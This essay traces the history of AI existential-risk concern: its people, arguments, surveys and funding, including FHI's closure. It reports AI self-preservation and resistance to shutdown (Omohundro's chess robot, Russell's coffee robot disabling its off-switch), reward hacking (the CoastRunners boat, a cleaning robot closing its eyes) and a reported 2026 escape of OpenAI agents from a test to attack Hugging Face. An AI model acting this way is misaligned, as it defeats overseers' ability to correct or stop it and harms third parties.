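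Tallinn's say in Anthropic seems to have diminished. He admitted in a 2026 podcast that small shareholders had less and less influence as the company grew. He had invested again in 2022, bringing his total over the two rounds to about $60 million by Forbes's estimate, but later investors diluted his share to roughly 1.15 per cent. Nobody outside the company can know what he told its leaders in private, or whether they acted on it.

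There is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down when it chooses to. Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* reports that in November 2026 the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Amodei also promised to wait fourteen days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. But the founders had left OpenAI over safety before Tallinn invested, so they might well have done this without him.

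His supporters can therefore make a better case by setting aside his influence and saying that he helped a careful company get started. Whether that was good depends on what the other companies would have done without Anthropic. If they were going to race anyway, it probably helps that one of the leaders is willing to delay. If Anthropic made them hurry, a six-week delay in 2026 may do little to offset that. Tallinn's use of the word "proliferation" suggests that he takes the second possibility seriously, but nobody has measured how much Anthropic sped up its rivals.

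At the price Anthropic set for its shares in November 2026, Forbes valued Tallinn's stake at $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid and about ninety times everything he had given to AI safety. He hopes to do good by giving his profits to nonprofits that work on AI safety. If he gives on that scale, the grants could matter far more than anything he said in person at an AI company.

Like other early shareholders, Tallinn can't sell his shares for some months after the flotation. The money may also come too late to do much for AI safety if it arrives just before human-level AI. That would follow if he was right in 2018, when he argued against waiting to give because money might soon be worthless.

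### Asking governments to stop

At the 2015 conference Tallinn compared AI to a rocket, whose builders should first maximise acceleration and then gradually make steering their main concern. He also called politics "a very blunt instrument" whose side effects usually outweigh its intended ones. By 2023 he wanted governments to limit the computing power companies could use to train a model, or at least to make companies register their largest experiments.

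In September 2026 he spent a week at the UN General Assembly in New York, warning people about the race to build AI. In early December he told the BBC that no government had grasped what would happen in the next few years if it didn't act, and he called for a moratorium on training new models. According to ERR's *Jaan Tallinn*, he would let people keep using existing models. He did see some progress, such as the Trump administration's decision to stop Anthropic from releasing one of its most advanced models.

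The Hindustan Times quotes Tallinn as saying, "There isn't action. I expect human extinction in the next few years." He seems to have meant this as a conditional prediction. According to Ta Nea's *«Έλεγχος ή αφανισμός»* (2026), a Greek report of the same interview, he said that humanity could face extinction within years if nobody took steps to keep AI under human control. Even so, this warning is much more urgent than the one he gave in 2020, when he told CNBC that humanity had a one-in-six chance of not surviving the century.

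Critics say that people in the industry call for limits to protect the companies already in the lead. Tallinn's proposal would do that to some extent, since Anthropic could go on selling Claude while newer companies had nothing to sell. But investors value Anthropic mainly for what they expect it to become, and a ban on training would probably wipe out much of its value. About three quarters of Tallinn's fortune is in Anthropic shares, so his proposal would cost him billions, which is fairly good evidence that he means it.

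Rauno Miljand, who manages Tallinn's investment firm, says they would have reason to celebrate even if Anthropic's value fell to zero, because it would probably mean that nobody had built a superintelligence and humanity had gained some extra years. That would be true if AI progress in general had stalled or governments had stopped the training, but Anthropic could also fail because a less careful company had built a superintelligence first.

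## How did AI researchers come to take part?

Until Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, most AI researchers ignored or dismissed the idea that their work might end humanity. A few, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, had been discussing it with transhumanists and Rationalists for years. Many more came to take the idea seriously over the next decade, as Bostrom's arguments spread, funding for safety research became available and AI improved faster than they had expected.

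### The first few

Legg finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his work. The thesis uses a measure of intelligence that he had developed with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the machine, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the machine can expect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. A 3-bit description gives a weight of 1/8, and a 10-bit description gives 1/1,024. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, but the formula reflects a common view among AI researchers that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different situations.

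In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A year later Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. When asked how likely human extinction was within a year of AI reaching roughly human level, he said the chance might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

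DeepMind's founders met their first major investor through the Singularity Institute. The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006 and invited both sceptics and believers. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco, and Peter Thiel invited them to a party at his house. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Hassabis expected everyone there to be asking for money, so he talked to Thiel about chess. Thiel invited them back the next day, and his firm, Founders Fund, invested. Jaan Tallinn also invested. He says in his talk for the Future of Life Institute that Founders Fund's representative, Luke Nosek, helped him raise safety concerns at DeepMind.

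Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took human-level AI seriously. Altman was partly teasing, since Yudkowsky by then wanted to shut such companies down, but Metz's account of the summit fits Altman's claim.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had taught at the University of Illinois, gave the worry a more general form. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), he imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It can play better with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to draughts, because it would then play less chess. The robot would have a reason to survive even if nobody had programmed it to, because survival helps with almost any goal. Omohundro expected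 machines to behave this way unless their designers took special care to prevent it.

### The sceptical panel

AI researchers first responded formally in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the main American society for AI (the AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. About two dozen prominent researchers took part, and they met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In their interim report, they were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines, but they wanted more research on how to predict and check the behaviour of complex systems.

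Horvitz told the New York Times that year that the profession had to respond sooner or later, because people who worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal. He also compared their ideas to the Rapture. So transhumanists and their allies had put the question on the profession's agenda without persuading many people of their answer.

Some of their arguments also reached students through the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google. Its third edition, dated 2010, discusses both Omohundro's chess program and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. But Russell and Norvig had raised the subject without the Rationalists in 1995, when they ended the first edition by asking what would happen if AI succeeded.

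Horvitz later helped start the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, which grew out of the panel. Its first report, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. According to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the third report, published in 2026, says that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". That is a marked change of tone, although the risks it discusses include cyberattacks and military AI as well as loss of control.

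### Bostrom's two theses

*Superintelligence* presented the case at book length to readers who didn't follow blogs. Bostrom's **orthogonality thesis** is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. Anyone who accepts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence should find this easy to believe, since their formula measures how much reward a machine can get and doesn't restrict what the reward is for.

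Bostrom's **instrumental convergence thesis** generalises Omohundro's argument. Some intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals, so a capable machine will probably pursue them whatever its own final goal is. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Together the theses suggest that a superintelligence might well have goals that people would hate, and would probably resist attempts to correct those goals. They don't show how likely this is. Bostrom says only that a machine can have almost any goal. Its designers may be good at choosing which one it gets.

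Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, objected in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that machines needn't have them because they didn't evolve. Bostrom can agree with much of this, because the orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone doesn't make anyone want power. The dispute is over whether a machine would seek power as a means to some other goal.

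Russell answered LeCun online with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If the coffee is worth 100 points and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, its expected score is 99. If disabling the switch loses it half a point but removes that risk, its expected score rises to 99.5, so it disables the switch even though it has no survival instinct or wish for power.

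LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards. A designer could subtract 1,000 points for disabling the switch. But the robot might then lock the door so that nobody could reach the switch, losing half a point but breaking no rule. In his talk, Tallinn repeats a similar example from Russell. If programmers tell a self-driving car to reach its destination as fast as possible, the passengers will arrive covered in vomit and chased by police helicopters. A speed limit wouldn't help much, because the car could still accelerate and brake violently. Russell argues that a machine will tend to push to an extreme whatever its designers forgot to mention.

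Russell prefers to build machines that are unsure what people want. In a 2016 paper, he and three colleagues at Berkeley analysed a robot that can either act at once or let a person decide whether to switch it off. For example, the robot might think its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40 per cent chance of leaving her 10 points worse off (these numbers are made up).

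| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Lets her decide, and she always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Lets her decide, and she guesses at random | half of 2 = 1 |

The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, as long as it is uncertain whether the plan is good and trusts her judgement. That reason disappears if the robot becomes sure that the plan is good or decides that she is guessing. A machine much cleverer than people might well reach one of those conclusions, so Russell's solution may fail in the case that worries people most. He still won the argument about coffee, since LeCun was relying on designers to foresee every loophole.

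### Puerto Rico

Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics. In January 2015 they brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about existential risk. They kept journalists out so everyone could speak freely.

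Their open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. An attached document listed research topics, starting with jobs and law. It divided the technical work into four parts: verification (did we build the system right?), validity (did we build the right system?), security against attackers, and control (if we got it wrong, can we fix it?). Thousands of people signed the letter, including LeCun. People who rejected Bostrom's case could also sign it, so the number of signatures shows that safety had become respectable, but not how many researchers feared for humanity.

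Elon Musk had tweeted the previous August that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and recommended Bostrom's book. Days after the conference he gave FLI $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 FLI chose 37 to share about $7 million, part of which came from Open Philanthropy. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to an AI policy centre that Bostrom would lead at Oxford with partners at Cambridge. Most of the other grants went to university researchers in fields such as machine learning, economics and law. In 2018 FLI awarded about $2 million more in a second round.

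Grants gave academics a reason to work on AI safety, whatever they believed about superintelligence. They also gave academics a reason to describe existing work as safety research, so some of the growth after 2015 may have been relabeled work.

### A robot that cleans offices

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) went further in making the subject ordinary. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. They defined accidents as harmful behaviour that designers didn't intend. They said that discussing accidents usually didn't require extreme scenarios, and used a cleaning robot as their main example.

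| Problem | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes |
| Scalable oversight | It must learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, without asking about every object |
| Safe exploration | It tries out new ways to mop and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
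| Distributional shift | It learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous in a factory |

Researchers could test all of these on small programs. Later in 2016, Amodei and Jack Clark, both by then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, so the program's designers used the score as the reward. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

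The boat example is a small-scale case of what Wiener warned about with the war-game computer, and anyone can watch the video. It is good evidence that programs exploit badly chosen goals, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the designers saw the problem and could switch the program off. A method that corrects the boat's program might not work on a machine that hides what it is doing.

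In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) describe AI safety as a field that took shape in the mid-2010s, with intellectual roots in Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. They trace AI ethics to older studies of how algorithms affect society, and say it gained momentum once AI systems were doing visible harm. Researchers in the two fields still largely work apart. So even technical AI safety got some of its questions from people who were writing about extinction, though a machine learning student could now study it without reading about extinction.

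### Why they started companies

Fear of AI also helped create two of the companies building it. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. That May he told Musk in an email that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email later came out in court. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Musk says he had also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for preferring people to digital minds. The view Musk attributes to Page is close to Moravec's.

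Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion. In 2023, Altman said Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start it. The founders were motivated partly by fear of advanced AI, but they also wanted its benefits and a chance to compete with Google for talent.

Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic later argued that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to those models. That may be true, but it gives a company a permanent reason to keep building the most capable models, however dangerous they become.

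When FLI was founded, DeepMind was the best-known company trying to build human-level AI. Seven years later it had at least two serious competitors, each founded partly out of distrust of an earlier company. This resembles Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, in which the right people had to build AI before something worse happened.

### What the surveys found

Bostrom had also tried to measure what AI researchers thought. He and Müller ran a survey at Oxford in 2012 and 2013, which they report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025; the date is that of a later online copy). They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31 per cent) replied. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040.

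Response rates and answers differed widely between the groups surveyed. Among people who had attended conferences on human-level AI, 65 per cent replied, and on average they gave a 24 per cent chance that it would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied, and their average was 8 per cent. Bostrom and Müller had told those 100 in a letter that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody answered, so by that standard it did not. The letter also said that Bostrom would use the results in *Superintelligence*, which may have put off people who disliked his ideas.

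AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run four much larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The middle columns of the table show the researchers' combined estimates of when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

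| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Median chance of extinction or something as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

In 2024, the date AI researchers gave for machines being able to do every occupation was 56 years later than the date for every task, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey published by Portfolio, says that the researchers who ran it don't fully understand the gap. The gap has shrunk from 105 years in 2022, but as long as it exists, neither date can be taken as what AI researchers expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, warns that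 surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can do.

The answers about extinction depend less on wording. The figures for 2016 and 2022 come from a question about whether the long-run effect of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The 2023 and 2024 figures come from a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is closer to Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions of the question used in 2023 produced a median of 5 per cent, and the other produced 10 per cent. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that another team's similar question got 2 per cent.

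The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but a small shift in opinion can cause such a jump because people usually answer in round numbers. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 per cent in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3 per cent in 2024.

Response rates are a bigger problem. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses in 2024 and heard back from 2,052 people, about 10 per cent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similar. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 34 per cent. For the previous survey, Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but worried people within each group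 may still have been more likely to reply.

Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. Before a public event at Harvard about the danger of AI, attendees answered almost the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023. Their median answer was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers.

Even researchers who see a real chance of extinction may worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Respondents were also evenly divided about the speed of progress over the next five years, with 34 per cent preferring faster progress, 34 per cent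 slower and 29 per cent the current pace.

The surveys suggest that progress in AI changed researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive before it changed their views of the danger. The largest shift in the forecasts, twelve years, came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5 per cent. Bostrom's book can't explain this shift, because it was published eight years earlier.

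### From a sentence to a slowdown

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, did not. The statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. But it included the word "extinction", which FLI had left out of its letter eight years earlier.

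Hinton and Bengio said AI had advanced faster than they expected. In a talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Bengio said researchers had thought AI would take "decades or centuries" and now thought it might take a few years. Their change of mind makes them better witnesses than people who learned the argument from Yudkowsky and never doubted it, because Hinton and Bengio had good reason to resist a conclusion that reflected badly on their life's work.

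The intelligence explosion, which the 2009 panel had doubted, also became a mainstream concern. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company staff can see unreleased models, but they work among people who expect dramatic progress, so it is hard to know which group to trust. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reported that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, but concluded only that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion could happen.

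In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Alex Zhao of OpenAI made his comparison with the Manhattan Project in a comment for it. The letter was about how fast companies should develop AI, an issue that affects their business far more directly than a call for research does.

That September Jacob Coxon, who had helped to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Christiano, who had helped to write a paper about a cleaning robot ten years earlier, then said there was a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

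Other researchers gave numbers. Several of these numbers come from the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* is the source for the last row.

| Who | Chance | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills everyone | Within ten years |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction | Within ten years |
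| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | No date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| More than 270 experts, for a project at MIT | 10% | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Within five years, without more safeguards |

Such figures are answers to different questions, though newspapers often put them side by side. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count in the last row. Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction, which is a good reason not to give much weight to the difference between his figure and Irving's.

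Some researchers still reject the case. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that designing a deadly virus is only the beginning. Someone also has to make it, with every step in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake ruins the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing a virus. The AI then wouldn't have to make the virus itself, but the person would still face the difficulties Xing describes. Xing's objection is strong against any particular virus scenario but weaker against the general worry, because people could lose control of AI in other ways.

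Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complains that predictions of doom can't be tested. She has a point about the numbers, since the world's survival until 2036 wouldn't prove Hinton's 10 per cent estimate wrong. But some of the assumptions behind the predictions can be tested, including Omohundro's claim that machines will seek whatever helps with their goals. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and attacked another company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. That is some evidence for Omohundro's claim, because nobody had told them to attack a real company and they did so in pursuit of another goal. It doesn't show that such agents could overpower everyone who might want to stop them.

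## Who paid for the institutes, and which have lasted?

The older institutes relied for years on gifts from one or two rich men. After 2015, grants drew many AI researchers into safety work. Open Philanthropy then became the main funder of several of the older institutes, and in 2022 a cryptocurrency exchange briefly promised even more money. FHI, the best known institute, closed in 2024 with much of its largest grant unspent.

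| Body | Founded | Host | Main funders | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, now MIRI | 2000 | None (a charity in California) | Peter Thiel, later Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency investors | Open; puts public campaigning ahead of research |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Oxford | James Martin, later Open Philanthropy | Closed in April 2024 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | None (an American charity) | Private donors, including Jaan Tallinn | Open, but very small |
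| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Cambridge | Tallinn, Templeton World Charity Foundation | Open |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | None (an American charity) | Elon Musk, Tallinn, later Vitalik Buterin | Open, with a large endowment |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Cambridge, with partners including Oxford | Leverhulme Trust | Open |
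| Global Priorities Institute | 2018 | Oxford | Open Philanthropy | Closed in July 2025 |

Both institutes that closed were at Oxford, but the two at Cambridge have lasted, so this kind of work can last at a university.

### Living on patrons

In 2006 Thiel offered to match other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute, up to $100,000, and he gave it more than $1 million over the next decade. The institute's budget was so small that one donor could make a large difference. Thiel later changed his mind. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he talked about an Antichrist who wants to stop science and gave Yudkowsky as an example of the type, but by then the institute had other donors.

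James Martin, FHI's first patron, supported it until he died in 2013. Sandberg (2024) lists most of FHI's income in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history written as the institute closed.

| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's school at Oxford, first grants | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The same school, for work on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
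| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| FLI's first round of grants | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3 million |

Amlin wanted research in return for its money. Insurers rely on the same few computer models of hurricanes and other disasters, and Amlin worried that a shared mistake could ruin many of them at once. If ten insurers all use a model that underestimates floods, all ten are in trouble, whereas if each used a different model, only one would be. In 2015, FHI and Amlin produced a way to score this danger. The work was useful, but Sandberg says it was not a natural fit for the institute, which handed it over to another group at Oxford.

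### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The couple had given more than $4 billion through it, according to its announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025). That money went to work on malaria, farm animals and housing as well as AI safety, which the organization has funded since 2015.

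Open Philanthropy's 2018 pledge of £13.3 million to FHI was the largest gift in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, according to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Open Philanthropy committed £6 million up front and set aside the rest for hiring. That £6 million exceeded everything FHI had received from the Oxford Martin School, Amlin and private donors combined (about £4.2 million). Newspapers later described Bostrom as backed by Elon Musk, whose £1 million gift was about a thirteenth of what Open Philanthropy pledged in 2018.

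Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants between 2017 and 2024 at $336 million, or 12 per cent of all its giving. This figure, from an analysis on LessWrong, probably understates Open Philanthropy's total support. It leaves out the first two years, which included a $1.2 million grant to FLI (listed in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*). Open Philanthropy also makes some grants in secret, as the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out.

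A separate programme covers catastrophic risks outside the dedicated funds for AI and biosecurity. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, it has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. However, the same page lists AI and bioengineering as the main concerns, and the programme's director is in charge of "capacity building", so much of the money has probably gone to recruiting and training people to work on those two dangers.

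Few people were paying for AI safety work in 2024. Tallinn gave about $44 million to AI safety that year (86 per cent of $51 million). Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants averaged about $42 million a year over the eight years to 2024. If 2024 was an average year for Open Philanthropy, it and Tallinn gave about $86 million between them, nearly all of it from fortunes made at Facebook and Skype. If everyone else together gave $30 million (a made-up figure), two households would have paid for about three-quarters of the work.

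Two donors who have thought about a subject for years can decide quickly and support research that a government committee would reject. But a researcher whom both turn down has few other funders to ask, and a fall in one company's share price can affect the whole field.

### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a well-known effective altruist, started the Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future. It seemed likely to make the field less dependent on Moskovitz. Its staff hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June they had committed $132 million, more than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in three average years, though the fund also supported other causes.

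FHI had recently moved to Trajan House, an office building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ough writes that for one summer every other person there seemed to be travelling to or from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, though Ough dates its collapse to October. It had been using its customers' money, and in 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before the bankruptcy, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some people had already left jobs or hired staff expecting the money. FTX's creditors could also try to recover grants that had already been paid. The charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to return nearly $27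 million.

Having two large donors protected the field less than it should have, because both were in difficulty at the same time. Open Philanthropy had less money after Meta, which owns Facebook, lost nearly two-thirds of its market value in 2022. That November, Open Philanthropy temporarily paused most new grants for work on the long-term future while it decided how to choose among a larger number of applicants.

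### Why Oxford closed FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In its closing statement, still on its website, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty, which housed it. From 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

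Sandberg describes this as "gradual suffocation". One of FHI's administrators invented a unit of work called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. By 2022 FHI could no longer update its own website.

Sandberg also blames FHI for putting too little effort into university politics, sending messages that other parts of the university misunderstood, and keeping an informal structure after it had grown too large for one. He worked there for 18 years and warns that his account isn't unbiased, so these admissions are more convincing than his complaints.

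The university has explained very little. Its spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers, according to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* in the student newspaper Cherwell. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. The university didn't mention the freeze in either statement. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him.

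Ough interviewed many of the people involved and found fault with both FHI and the university. FHI's staff annoyed the university by using Gmail instead of Outlook and by travelling without risk assessments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He is a good witness because he also helped set up CSER, which has survived inside a university. Several staff told Ough that relations got worse when the faculty appointed a new chair in 2018. The chair declined to comment, so most of the detail in Ough's account comes from FHI's side.

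Some of the frustration was with Bostrom. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with Oxford. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it had set the institute back by about a year.

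Cherwell and other newspapers focused more on two scandals: FTX and an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians in 1996, in which he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published the email with an apology in January 2023 because he had heard that a critic was about to publish it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

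The scandals didn't cause the freeze, which began about two years before either one. They may have made it easier to close an institute that was already shrinking. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the decision, but the university would have had good reasons to say so even if that weren't true.

FHI didn't close for lack of money either. Much of the 2018 grant was for new staff, whom FHI wasn't allowed to hire. Nor did Oxford object to the subject, since within four months it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough sees the lab as a replacement for FHI. Its creation casts some doubt on the claim that the university lacked the capacity, although a new lab in a philosophy faculty may need much less administration than an institute that wanted to hire biologists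 and software engineers.

The most likely explanation is that the faculty had come to see FHI as more trouble than it was worth. FHI had outgrown the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, once its assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The faculty may have had better reasons, but it hasn't made them public.

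FHI's staff had foreseen some of this. In 2019 they listed risks to the institute's existence, apparently in a Google document that stayed private. Many staff members suggested some kind of administrative obstacle. Another suggestion was that too much of FHI's research would stay in private Google documents and never influence anyone.

### Satisfying a faculty or satisfying donors

A university centre like FHI doesn't control its own bank account or choose its staff freely. In 2020 a team led by Jan Kulveit was forecasting the spread of Covid-19, and a donor offered to pay for forecasts covering the whole world. The team would have had to hire outside software engineers, which made the grant too difficult for the university to accept, so the larger project never happened. Open Philanthropy's money also gave it little power over the faculty. FHI asked it to press the vice-chancellor for more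 independence, but according to FHI's staff, this was badly received.

FHI gave researchers contracts of two or three years because it is almost impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, and it kept only about 30 per cent of them after their first contract. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, but it also meant that the faculty could close the institute without dismissing anyone, by waiting for the contracts to run out.

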